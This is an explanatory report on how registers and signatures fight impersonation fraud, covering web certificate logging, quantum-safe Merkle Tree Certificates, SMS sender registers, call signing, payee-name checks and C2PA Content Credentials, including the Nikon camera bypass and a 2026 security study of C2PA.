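Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla control the main lists of trusted certificate authorities. Rijo (2026) explains in *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates* that no mainstream browser will accept certificates from an authority missing from those lists. Because so few companies control the lists, logging could spread across the web without a treaty or a new law.

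This arrangement gives private companies a great deal of power, and governments have challenged it. A 2021 draft of European Union rules on electronic identity would have made browsers trust authorities that member states had approved. In 2023 ten organisations, including Mozilla and Cloudflare, warned that this would probably weaken security. The two sides disagree about whether public officials or browser makers are better at excluding careless authorities. The Fina case gives the browser makers some support. Fina was on an EU list of trusted providers, and three of the four big browser programmes had left it out, although Microsoft's had accepted it.

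Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Chrome and Firefox stop requiring proof of logging if their list of trusted logs is more than 70 days old. This is probably because an outdated browser would otherwise reject valid certificates recorded in newer logs. Someone who never updates their browser therefore loses the protection.

### Why detection comes too late for some victims

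A false certificate works as soon as the authority issues it, while its entry may take a day to appear in the log. Then a monitor has to fetch the entry, the bank has to read the alert, and the authority has to revoke the certificate. Revocation takes time to reach every device, and a thief who only wants passwords may need just a few hours.

Requiring log operators to check each request first would not obviously help. They would have to repeat the certificate authority's work of establishing who controls each domain, for tens of millions of certificates a day, and their check could fail in the same way.

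The main benefit of Certificate Transparency is that an authority's mistakes leave public evidence with its signature on them. People found rogue certificates in the logs from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, and browser makers later stopped trusting it. The threat of losing that trust gives honest authorities a reason to be careful. It doesn't deter a hacker with stolen keys, but any certificate that a modern browser would accept will normally appear in the public logs, where it can reveal the break-in.

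Certificate Transparency does much less against ordinary fake websites. A certificate shows that its holder controls a web address. A forger who registers an address resembling the bank's can get a certificate for it legitimately, then fill the site with AI-written pages in the bank's style. The certificate authority has made no mistake, and the log entry is accurate. The bank's monitor can search for similar names, but it will turn up many harmless ones too.

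### Merkle Tree Certificates

A new kind of certificate would make logging part of issuing. The immediate reason for it is that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures websites use now, and the replacements are much larger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares current signatures of as little as 64 bytes with those of ML-DSA-44, a quantum-resistant method, which take 2,420 bytes. A certificate needs three signatures, one from its authority and one for each of two logging promises, so with ML-DSA-44 they would total 7,260 bytes. *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that simply swapping in the new signatures would push the opening exchange with a website past 10 kilobytes and break about 5% of connections on real networks.

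Today an authority signs a certificate and someone then submits it to a log. Under the new design, the authority runs its own log and certifies the bank's details by adding them to it. The authority then signs the root of the tree and the roots of its sections, so one signature covers every entry beneath. Outside organisations called cosigners check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures, and some also keep a copy of the log. The certificate consists of the bank's details, an inclusion proof and these signatures.

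On each new connection, the browser performs the calculation from the four-entry example, a check that browsers now skip. The proof arrives with the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to ask a log for it, which removes the privacy objection. Leaving a certificate out of the log also becomes much harder, because a certificate without an entry has no valid proof.

A more compact version of the certificate contains no signatures from the authority or cosigners. Browsers download selected roots in the background, so the certificate needs only an inclusion proof leading to one of them. Even for a billion entries, this proof is 960 bytes, less than half the length of one ML-DSA-44 signature. If the browser is up to date, the whole opening exchange contains one signature, one public key and one inclusion proof (InfoQ, 2025). That signature is the website's own and proves that it holds the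 secret key.

According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), it is impossible to issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. This holds only if the authority actually uses a public tree. The authority now keeps its own log, so it could put a false entry in a private one. Cosigners guard against this. Chrome's test rules require full-size certificates to have signatures from the authority and from another organisation that copies its log, so an authority would need a dishonest partner to hide an entry (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). Apple's policy is stricter, with rules for three cosignatures and seven-day validity (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*).

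If a forger deceives a certificate authority, the authority will still log the false entry and issue a working certificate, so somebody still has to watch the logs. Shorter lifetimes would limit the harm. Fina's certificates were valid for a year, while Chrome's test rules allow at most 7 or 47 days. But the evidence may also disappear sooner, because the same rules require an entry to stay available for only 14 days after the certificate expires, which is about two months after issue for a 47-day certificate. Cloudflare took far longer than that to notice Fina's first certificate. Under these rules, the issuer could have deleted the entry by then, although independent monitors might have kept a copy.

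In early December 2026 these certificates were close to public use. The design was a working draft, last revised on 1 November, according to *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, a page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Google and Cloudflare had tried the certificates on real Chrome traffic, with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each one. Google plans to admit a first group of experienced log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and to open the programme to other authorities in the third quarter.

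Cloudflare wants to be among the first to issue them. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that the company aims to be ready by the end of March 2027 but still needs Chrome's approval. Let's Encrypt, which issues a large share of the web's free certificates, chose the same design in June 2026. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for making all its systems quantum-resistant from 2029 to 2027 because AI had accelerated research on breaking cryptography.

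Feisty Duck, a publisher of guides to web security, notes that certificate authorities will have to run the old and new systems side by side, and that Google is doing most of the work. While browsers accept both kinds of certificate, an attacker who can forge the old kind does not need to forge the new kind. Google plans to let websites opt out of the old kind, so that browsers refuse it for those sites, but not before the third quarter of 2027.

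## Do registers of senders, callers and payees reduce fraud?

Browser makers could impose Certificate Transparency because nearly everyone reaches websites through one of a few browsers. Phone companies and banks have similar control over texts, calls and transfers, and several governments now make them check names or numbers before passing these on. Scams that use these channels are far more common than land fraud, so officials can compare the number of cases before and after a new rule. But governments usually brought in several rules at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

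### Sender names in Singapore

A sender ID is the name, such as "MyBank", that a phone shows instead of a number at the top of a text. For years, almost anyone who bought a bulk-texting service could enter almost any name, and the phone would put the message in the same thread as the genuine ones. In December 2021 and January 2022, scammers did this to text customers of OCBC, a Singapore bank, under the bank's own name. About 790 people lost a total of S$13.7 million.

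A sender register reserves each name for the organisation that registered it. Phone companies check the name on a text against the register and block or label the text if the sender has no right to the name. Singapore started a pilot in August 2021, but the communications ministry told parliament that spoofed texts using registered names still reached phones (MCI, 2022). In March 2022 the telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), replaced the pilot with a voluntary register that blocked such texts, and over 120 organisations had joined by August (IMDA, 2022). Registration became compulsory on 31 January 2023, and IMDA told the public to be careful with any text labelled "Likely-SCAM" from that date (*Enhanced measures against scam SMS*, 2023).

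IMDA has published before-and-after figures for both stages. For the voluntary register, it counted a 64% fall in SMS scams between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to the telecoms news site Mobile World Live. The starting quarter included much of the OCBC attack, so cases would probably have fallen even without the register. Around then, banks were also removing clickable links from their texts and emails and giving customers a "kill switch" to freeze their accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five things you should know about the annual scams and cybercrime report* (2023).

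IMDA reports that SMS scam cases fell 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. It doesn't name the earlier period it used for comparison, and phone companies had begun scanning texts for scams in 2022. Still, this figure is more convincing than the first. The number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by December 2023, so the rule changed what scammers could do, and the low level seems to have lasted. The Singapore Police Force counted 1,285 scams in 2024 in which the scammer made contact by SMS, about 2.5% of the year's total of 51,501 given in its *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

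### Did the scammers move?

Total fraud in Singapore kept growing. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 13,576 scams in the first half of 2022, 22,853 in the first half of 2023, when registration became compulsory, and 26,563 in the first half of 2024. Cases that began on social media rose from 7,539 in 2022 to 13,725 in 2023, according to police data in Malay Mail (2024).

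Scammers driven off SMS can account for only part of that rise. If the 70% fall lasted until 2024, the earlier rate would have been about 4,300 SMS cases a year, and the register and the measures around it would have removed about 3,000 of them. Social media cases alone grew by about 6,200 in one year, so even if every displaced scammer had moved to Facebook or Instagram, about half of that growth would have another cause. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how many SMS scams there would have been in 2024 without the register.

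Direct evidence from Singapore shows that some scammers moved to other messaging apps. The country's register covers SMS but not Apple's iMessage or Google Messages, whose messages appear alongside ordinary texts. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025) describes scammers using registered names on those services, including over 120 cases in which they posed as SingPost, the postal service. In November 2025 the police ordered both companies to stop accounts from posing as government agencies, and to show an unknown sender's profile name less prominently than the phone number, or not at all. In the first half of 2026 the Singapore Police Force was still seeing fake courier messages on iMessage, but they now came from overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters. These messages don't use a registered name, so a register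 of names can't catch them.

Total scams eventually fell, by 27.6% in 2025 and by another 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The compulsory register was two years old by then, so it is unlikely to be the cause. The police attribute the fall to the orders issued to Apple, Google and Meta, the blocking of scam websites, and tougher enforcement.

### Australia's newer register

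The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) runs a similar register. Phone companies must check that a customer has a "clear and legitimate reason" to use a name, such as a matching business name or trademark (ACMA, 2025). Since 1 July 2026 they have had to replace every unregistered name with "Unverified". ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) explains that phones will group these texts in a single thread. A fake bank message therefore no longer appears beneath the bank's real ones, but a message from a genuine shop that never registered may appear among the fakes.

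The early results show more about how the system works than how much money it saves. The baseline is the A$13.8 million that Australians lost to SMS scams in the first nine months of 2025, according to JD Supra's *Australia*, a legal briefing. But the rule covers only half of 2026, and organisations were registering their names before it began. A fair comparison will need at least a full year of losses and figures for the messaging apps that the register doesn't cover.

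### How phone companies sign calls

Singapore took a blunter approach in December 2022, when its phone companies began to block calls from abroad that displayed Singapore numbers. IMDA counted about 700 million such calls in the first nine months of 2022 and 18 million in the same months of 2023. Yet police figures in The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) show that scams by fake government officials rose from 1,504 cases in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, and nine in ten involved phone calls. Scammers can still call from foreign numbers or obtain local ones. The police cut off more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026. Fake-official scams fell to 1,363 cases in those months, from 1,772 a year earlier, as the government also limited how many SIM cards one person could hold.

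The United States instead has phone companies sign calls, under technical standards known as STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the federal telecoms regulator, describes how the caller's phone company puts the calling number, its own identity and a grade into a small block of data, signs it digitally and sends it with the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key, and can feed the result into the software that blocks calls or labels them as likely spam.

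The grade, or attestation level, records what the signing company knows:

- **A:** The company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use this number.
- **B:** The company knows its customer but hasn't verified the right to the number.
- **C:** The company can vouch for neither, often because the call came in from abroad.

Even a correct A does not establish what matters most to the person answering, which is whether the caller is who they claim to be. Suppose a scammer sets up a shell company, opens an account with a small phone company and rents 200 numbers. The phone company knows its customer and supplied the numbers, so it can properly sign every call with an A. The scammer then rings people and claims to be their bank's fraud team, perhaps with a cloned voice. The signature is still valid because the system does not check that claim.

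Some companies also give A grades to calls that don't qualify. In the best-known case, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A grades to 3,978 calls that used faked numbers and played a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice.

### How many bad calls carry good signatures?

The most direct figure comes from TNS (2026), which analyses about 1.9 billion call events a day for more than 150 phone companies. Its software tagged 10% to 12% of the calls that passed the signature check in the first half of 2026 as unwanted. Other figures are much higher or lower, mainly because they describe different groups of calls. The FCC quotes two from submissions by Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, and the American Bankers Association. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises work by the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls to their source. TransNexus'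 *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on hundreds of phone companies that use the company's software.

| Calls examined | Finding | Measured by | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that passed the signature check | 10–12% unwanted | TNS | First half of 2026 |
| Confirmed spoofed calls | 17% had an A | TNS | First half of 2026 |
| Illegal calls | 48% had an A | Numeracle, in FCC | Letter of October 2025 |
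| 12,900 calls that spoofed 47 banks, retailers and health firms | Over half had an A or B | American Bankers Association, in FCC | Submission to the FCC's call-branding consultation |
| Suspected illegal calls that investigators traced | 65% signed by the company where the call began | Industry Traceback Group, in TransNexus | 2025 |
| Calls with an A | 1.6% robocalls, against 3.2% of all calls | TransNexus | August 2026 |

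An A carries some information. About 34% of all calls in TransNexus's data had one in August, against 17% of the spoofed calls in TNS's data. If the two companies saw similar traffic, an A roughly halved the odds that a number was fake. TransNexus's own robocall rates suggest a reduction of about the same size. Numeracle's 48%, however, would make an A more common on illegal calls than on calls in general. Much of that gap may come from illegal callers who use numbers they control, as the scammer with 200 rented numbers does. These companies also sell remedies for the problem.

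A missing signature is weak evidence of fraud, because only 54.8% of the calls that reached TransNexus's customers in August were signed. TNS puts the share at about 85% for traffic between the seven largest American phone companies and the rest of the network, but around 20% for smaller companies. Older telephone equipment strips signatures from calls, so a legitimate call can lose its signature just as a photograph can lose its metadata.

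### Has signing reduced unwanted calls?

Official American figures show little sign that registers reduce fraud. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that complaints to the Federal Trade Commission rose to 2.6 million in fiscal year 2025, most of them about illegal robocalls. Robocall complaints were still well below their peak, but that peak came in 2017, four years before the large phone companies had to sign calls. The number of complaints also depends on how many people choose to file them.

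*Robocalls* (2026), a paper on spam and fraud in international calls, cites researchers who say signing failed to cut robocalls because it cannot fully authenticate calls from other countries or calls that pass through old circuits, and because robocallers have adapted to these gaps. Traceback data seem to conflict with the explanation about foreign calls, since about 50% of traces ended abroad in 2020 but fewer than 10% did in 2025. However, investigators rely on each phone company's own statement of where it is based, and some companies had filed in the FCC's database under stolen identities. Part of the apparent shift to the United States may therefore be foreign callers registered as American.

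The greater weakness is that signers seldom lose their right to sign. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), the industry body in charge, had more than 1,900 participating companies at the end of 2025. According to STI-GA (2026), it withdrew the credentials of 99 companies that year for unpaid fees and of another 99 for missing revenue data, and reinstated 60 of them. Seven more lost credentials after the FCC deleted their entries from its database. The FCC says that STI-GA reports no permanent removals on its own initiative for any other reason, despite widespread reports of false grades. The FCC also knows of no certificate authority that STI-GA has expelled.

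Browser makers made certificate authorities more careful by expelling Symantec. Phone companies that sign calls dishonestly have faced less risk of expulsion. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring STI-GA, which governs call signing, to vet companies before letting them sign, to share information with traceback investigators, and to permanently remove violators. The trust list behind Content Credentials will also depend on its managers' willingness to expel dishonest signers.

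Signing has a clearer benefit after a fraudulent call. Each signature identifies the company that applied it, so investigators can trace the call faster. Whether that reduces fraud depends on how regulators use the information.

Singapore's banks are trying a different check. When a bank calls a customer, its app now shows a notification, so the customer can confirm that the bank is calling without having to judge the voice or the number. The police mention no measured results yet.

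### Does the account belong to the payee?

A payee-name check tells the payer, before a bank transfer, whether the account belongs to the person or firm they mean to pay. The payer types a name and account details, the recipient's bank compares them with its records, and the payer sees a match, a close match or no match, but can still send the money after a warning. Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, began in 2020 at the largest banking groups, and the Payment Systems Regulator later extended it to about 400 more firms. Since October 2025 an EU regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check free of charge.

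The check is best at catching honest mistakes. Someone who mistypes a digit wants to reach the right account, so a warning is enough to make them look again. The check can also stop some of the payment diversion that house buyers face, because a buyer who types the solicitor's name learns that the account belongs to somebody else. SurePay, which supplies the check in the Netherlands, has reported falls of 67% in misdirected payments and 81% in invoice fraud, but these are the company's own figures for the two problems that suit its product best.

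Fraud in which the victim is persuaded to pay is harder to stop. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, recorded about £456 million of such losses in 2019, the last year before the check, and about £451 million in 2024, after a peak of £583 million in 2021. Reported cases rose from about 122,000 to about 186,000 between 2019 and 2024. Overall losses therefore did not fall much, but this doesn't prove that the check failed, because online shopping grew in those years, more firms joined the scheme, and banks had to reimburse most victims from October 2024. The euro-area check became compulsory only in October 2025, so there is very little data for evaluating it.

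Singapore's police figures help explain why the effect is limited. In 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, the victims made the transfers themselves. The most common type was the e-commerce scam (3,865 cases), in which a seller typically takes the money and never sends the goods. The seller can pass a name check by giving the real name on the account. Name checks are much better suited to business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. It made up only 262 of the 16,821 cases, but 14% of the money lost.

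A fraudster who has won the victim's trust can also explain the warning away. Fake officials in Singapore tell people to move their savings to a government "safety account", and a frightened person may accept that such an account has an odd name. Other victims hand over cash, gold or watches in person, so no bank can check the recipient.

The name shown to payers must also come from a record that the recipient doesn't control. PayNow, Singapore's instant transfer service, let customers choose the nickname that payers saw, and scammers used nicknames to pose as legitimate people or organisations. Banks withdrew nicknames for retail customers on 6 June 2026.

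### Clone firms

Checking a register can also help a fraudster who impersonates a firm listed on it. A clone firm copies the name, registration number and address of a real investment company but gives its own phone number, email address or website. A careful investor searches the official register, finds the company listed and authorised, and pays the impostor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which keeps such a register, said that victims had reported losing more than £78 million to clone firms in 2020, an average of about £45,000 each. The total excludes unreported losses.

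Clone scams add nothing to the register, so stricter vetting of new entries would not stop them. In the false adviser filings on the SEC's system, by contrast, the fraudster creates the entry. Impostors in the FCC's database combine both methods by filing entries in the names of real companies.

The remedy is to take the contact details from the register too. An investor who calls the number listed there reaches the real firm, which can say whether it made the offer. This works because, as with the proposed letter to a landowner's address in Virginia, the fraudster didn't supply the contact details. It fails if the register has no phone number, if the number is out of date, or if the investor follows a link to a fake copy of the register.

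### Badges that anyone can buy

Social networks run a kind of register when they mark accounts as verified. Twitter, now X, used to give its blue check mark to prominent accounts after staff confirmed who ran them. In November 2022 it began selling a mark that looked the same by subscription, so a blue check could simply mean that the account holder had paid. Within days an impostor with a blue check posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologise for the confusion.

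On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Of that, €45 million was for the check mark on "verified" accounts, and the rest was for failings in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. The Commission found the check mark's design deceptive because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, which made it harder for users to judge whether an account was authentic.

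The law does not oblige platforms to verify their users, so X could comply by checking identities or by no longer presenting paid accounts as verified. Checking identities would resemble Australia's rule for sender names, which requires someone to check an applicant's claim to a name before the label appears. No longer presenting paid accounts as verified would remove a false assurance but leave users with no identity check.

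## What does a valid Content Credential prove?

A Content Credential describes a single file, unlike X's blue check, which describes an account. When a credential passes every check, the viewer knows that an approved device or program signed certain statements about the file, and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature covers.

### From camera to viewer

Suppose Priya photographs a flooded high street with a phone that supports the C2PA standard. She crops the picture on her laptop and sends it to a newspaper. The newspaper publishes it on its website, which, unlike many platforms, keeps the credential in the file. A reader downloads the picture and opens it in a tool that checks credentials.

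When Priya presses the shutter, the phone's software writes a set of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. One might record that a camera captured the picture, and others the phone's model or settings. The software adds a hash of the picture to the statements, then signs the whole set with a secret key held in the phone. The statements, the signature and the phone's certificate form a manifest, which the phone stores inside the picture file.

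The hash and signature work as they did for the bank's notice, so a forger can't edit the statements or move them to another picture. The statements can still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes.

The phone then sends the signature to a timestamp service, which returns a signed note of the time. With this note, a tool can still accept the signature years after the phone's certificate expires, as long as the timestamp is from before the expiry date.

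Cropping changes the picture, so the phone's hash no longer matches it. Priya's editing program therefore writes a second manifest with its own statement ("cropped"), a new hash and a new signature, and cites the phone's manifest as an "ingredient". The reader's tool can check both signatures, but it can compare only the second hash with the picture, because the file no longer contains the part Priya cut off. To link the two versions, the reader has to trust that the editing program opened the right photograph and recorded every change. Apple (2026) objects to this part of the design, arguing that an attacker could compromise any program in the editing chain without the viewer being able to tell.

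Finally, the tool traces each certificate back to the authority that issued it and checks whether that authority is on C2PA's trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) defines two passing results. "Trusted" means that the credential is intact and the signer is on the list. "Valid" means only that the credential is intact, so a forger can get this result with a homemade certificate. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reports that he tried a forged image of that kind and the tool flagged it as signed by an untrusted source.

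| Step | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | What the phone's software recorded | Whether the record is accurate |
| Hash | The picture is the one the software signed | Any part of the file that the hash skips |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the statements | Who holds the key |
| Timestamp | The signature existed by that time | When the shutter opened |
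| Edit | The editing program signed a list of changes | Whether the list is complete |
| Trust list | An approved authority issued the certificate | Whether someone has since compromised the device or its key |

### Who gets onto the trust list?

C2PA created an official trust list in version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, but ran it internally at first. The list is now part of a conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025 and covers products that create credentials, tools that check them, and certificate authorities. A separate list names approved timestamp services. Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the main list in mid-2026, whereas browsers trust hundreds of authorities, so a forger has fewer authorities to fool.

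*C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, explains how a company applies. The company signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits diagrams and documents that show how its product works. If the product creates credentials, the company must also describe how the product generates and stores its keys and resists misuse. Programme staff raise any questions. An accepted product joins a public list and can then get signing certificates from an approved authority. C2PA notes that the authority may ask for live evidence, such as proof from the device's security hardware.

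Each certificate carries an assurance level, indicating how confident a checker can be that the product's signatures reflect its intended behaviour. The programme uses two levels, although slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project, mention four. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level. The level a product reaches applies to its design, and the certificate in a particular phone may carry a lower one.

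A high assurance level means little if the product's intended behaviour is weak. For example, a phone could protect its key perfectly but be designed to leave the photograph's location out of what it signs.

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, over 120 more companies had expressed interest, and applicants faced a queue. C2PA tells buyers that a listing is an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. The evidence behind that signal was thin at first. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a presentation given just before the launch, applicants in the first phase could declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to start quickly.

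### Nikon's camera signs an AI image

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let owners of its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way to bypass the feature.

The weakness was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture and lets the photographer pick an existing file from the memory card as the first exposure. Horshack had two Z6 III cameras, only one with signing switched on. He photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with the camera without signing switched on. He then used that file as the first exposure on the signing camera, which signed the result as its own photograph.

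Nikon suspended the service at once. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how, over the next few weeks, Horshack generated an AI image of a pug flying an airliner, converted it into Nikon's raw file format and ran it through the same mode. The camera signed the result, an exact copy of the AI image without the blur or glare that might reveal a photograph of a screen.

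The camera held a properly issued certificate and correctly signed the data its software gave it. Nobody stole a key or broke a signature, and every check in the table would have passed. The software had wrongly treated a file on a card as an image captured through the lens.

Nikon's suspension stopped new owners from obtaining certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. In mid-September, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. Honest owners lost their proof because Nikon could not distinguish their photographs from Horshack's pug picture.

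The forgery still passed in public checking tools. C2PA's software could check whether an authority had revoked a certificate, but the tools didn't run this check by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images correctly failed. He asked the maintainers of one widely used tool to change the default.

Sources disagree about when the revocation took effect. PetaPixel reported it on 22 September 2025, while the security study in the next part dates it to November. That study, dated 23 April 2026, describes a tool that accepted the certificate "over six months later", which fits September better than November. On either date, the tool still accepted the revoked certificate many months later.

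### What did the 2026 security analysis find?

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest independent examination of the C2PA standard. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz runs a photo forensics service and has criticised C2PA for years, so the team did not start out neutral, but other people can test the files it uses as its main examples.

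The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, an early version of the conformance programme and several public checking tools. They also took photographs with a Pixel 10 to see what it signed. They analysed the underlying protocol with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that works through the essentially different ways an exchange can unfold when an attacker interferes. Treitz used Tamarin for a similar analysis of Certificate Transparency. The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the announcement of a talk about the work, reports that the signer and the checker reliably end up with the same statements but may end up with different timestamps.

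The signature in a Content Credential cannot cover its timestamp, because the timestamp service stamps a signature that already exists. Anyone who holds the file can therefore replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a picture, and the checking tools displayed the new date without a warning.

An honest timestamp service stamps only the current time, so this trick should make a picture look newer but not older. Someone could still replace the stamp on Priya's flood photograph a year later and offer the photograph as evidence of a flood that never happened. The phone may also have recorded its own time in the signed statements, but a reader would have to notice the conflict. The team proposes that devices put timestamped statements inside the signed data, where nobody could swap them.

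Revocation checks are optional because they raise a privacy problem. The specification permits only the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the tool asks a server about one particular certificate. The request reveals to the server's operator that somebody is looking at a file from that signer. Browsers don't ask Certificate Transparency logs for proofs for the same reason. Golaszewski and colleagues want the checks to be compulsory and recommend using revocation lists, which the specification forbids. The tool would download a list of all withdrawn certificates and search it on the reader's own machine, so nobody else would learn which certificate it was checking.

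C2PA offers another way to avoid the privacy problem. According to its security documentation, the signer can fetch the certificate's status when signing and store it in the file. This would catch a forger who uses a certificate that an authority has already withdrawn. It would not have caught the pug image, because Nikon's certificates were still valid when Horshack's camera signed it.

Certified tools also contradicted one another. Adobe's Inspect reported a valid signature on the picture signed by the Nikon camera, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation. In other cases, tools disagreed about whether AI had made an image. The team attributes these contradictions to credentials that omit the version of the standard they follow, and to rules that let tools ignore malformed entries. A forger, or a politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph,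 can send people to whichever tool gives the answer that suits them.

The signature doesn't cover every part of a file. A manifest contains a hash of the file, and that hash can't cover the manifest itself, so the standard lets software list "exclusion ranges" for the hash to skip. Signers can also exclude details that a photographer may want to delete later, such as where a picture was taken. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of the phone's photographs, and Proofmode Verify, a certified tool, showed the false location without detecting the change.

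This is a serious weakness for news photographs, because their location is often disputed. The team suggests additional signatures instead. If the phone signed the location separately, for example, Priya could delete it without damaging the rest of the credential, but a forger who altered it would break its signature.

Golaszewski and colleagues describe an official image that Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot. It passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. They point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and broadcasters to keep records of political advertisements for two years.

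According to C2PA, tools can validate a manifest indefinitely, even after its certificate expires. That should be true of a file with a sound timestamp from a service the tool still trusts, but the Arizona image shows a signer cannot count on it in practice. A reader who sees that an official picture has failed its check may well be misled into suspecting tampering.

The sixth finding is that C2PA certifies products largely on what companies report about themselves, without examining their source code or testing how they behave. The team also found that the programme sets no security requirements for tools that check credentials, which helps to explain why certified tools disagree. The programme was less than a year old when the study appeared, and it deliberately relied on applicants' word at first. But buyers see the same listing whether or not anyone has tested the product.

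Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails to meet its own two security goals, which are to reveal tampering with a credential's statements and with the protected part of the file. This goes further than the earlier talk announcement, according to which C2PA does make tampering with the statements evident. The difference depends mostly on whether the attacker has a working key. Without one, an attacker cannot alter the signed statements or the protected picture unnoticed, and none of the study's main examples does so. With a stolen or misused key, the attacker can sign anything, and tools that skip revocation checks will keep accepting it. This second situation is realistic, since Horshack needed only a shop-bought camera.

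The team advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until these problems are fixed. This advice is sound if relying on C2PA means treating a successful validation as sufficient on its own. An editor who uses a credential as one clue and also asks the photographer for the original file takes much less risk.

### How much has C2PA fixed?

Golaszewski and colleagues say some of their suggestions were adopted before the study appeared, in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification, dated 5 January 2026. For instance, the Pixel 10 software originally did not sign important camera data. But the location example comes from a Pixel 10 Pro, so the phone's signature still has a gap.

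In its description of version 2.3, C2PA highlights new features, such as credentials for live video and plain text documents, and more specific records of edits. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and was still current in July. Golaszewski and colleagues say it addressed none of their remaining concerns.

C2PA published its deployment guidance on 8 July 2026, eleven weeks after the study, but the guidance doesn't mention the study and parts of it are hard to reconcile with the findings. It defines a "valid" credential as one where nobody has tampered with the content, but a Pixel photograph still passes validation after its location has been changed. It also advises caution with files whose credentials are invalid. That is sensible for a new file, but it casts unwarranted doubt on an Arizona election image whose certificate has expired.

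C2PA could fix much of this without redesigning the standard. It could require tools to check for revoked certificates and test them all against the same set of files, including Horshack's pug. It would also have to remove products that fail. The managers of American call signing have rarely removed dishonest phone companies.

### Why can a genuine camera sign a false scene?

Better rules for checking credentials would not have stopped the Nikon camera from signing the pug image. Whether a camera signs such an image depends on where in the device the signing happens.

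Most cameras sign a picture only after the sensor has sent raw values to a processor and software has filled in colours, corrected for the lens and compressed the result. Secure hardware, a chip that holds the signing key and never releases it, stops a thief from copying the key to a computer and signing images there. But the chip signs whatever the software sends it, and an attacker can interfere before the image reaches the chip. Goedecke cites Krawetz's argument that someone with a camera development kit can feed a ready-made image to a camera that behaves as if it were taking a photograph.

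Apple moved the signature to the start of this sequence. Its Reference Image feature, launched with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, is an optional mode that doesn't use C2PA. Each sensor creates its own secret key in the factory. In this mode, the sensor signs the raw values as soon as it captures them, and its own software cannot alter them. Horshack's method should fail because a file from a memory card never passes through the sensor. Injecting an image between the sensor and the processor should fail too.

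Apple also handles time differently. The phone collects a signed timestamp every 15 minutes on average. If it collected one at 14:00, Priya took her picture at 14:09 and the phone collected another at 14:10, then the picture dates from between 14:00 and 14:10. The sensor signs the first timestamp along with the picture, so she could not have taken it before 14:00. A standard C2PA timestamp sets only the latest time the picture could have been taken.

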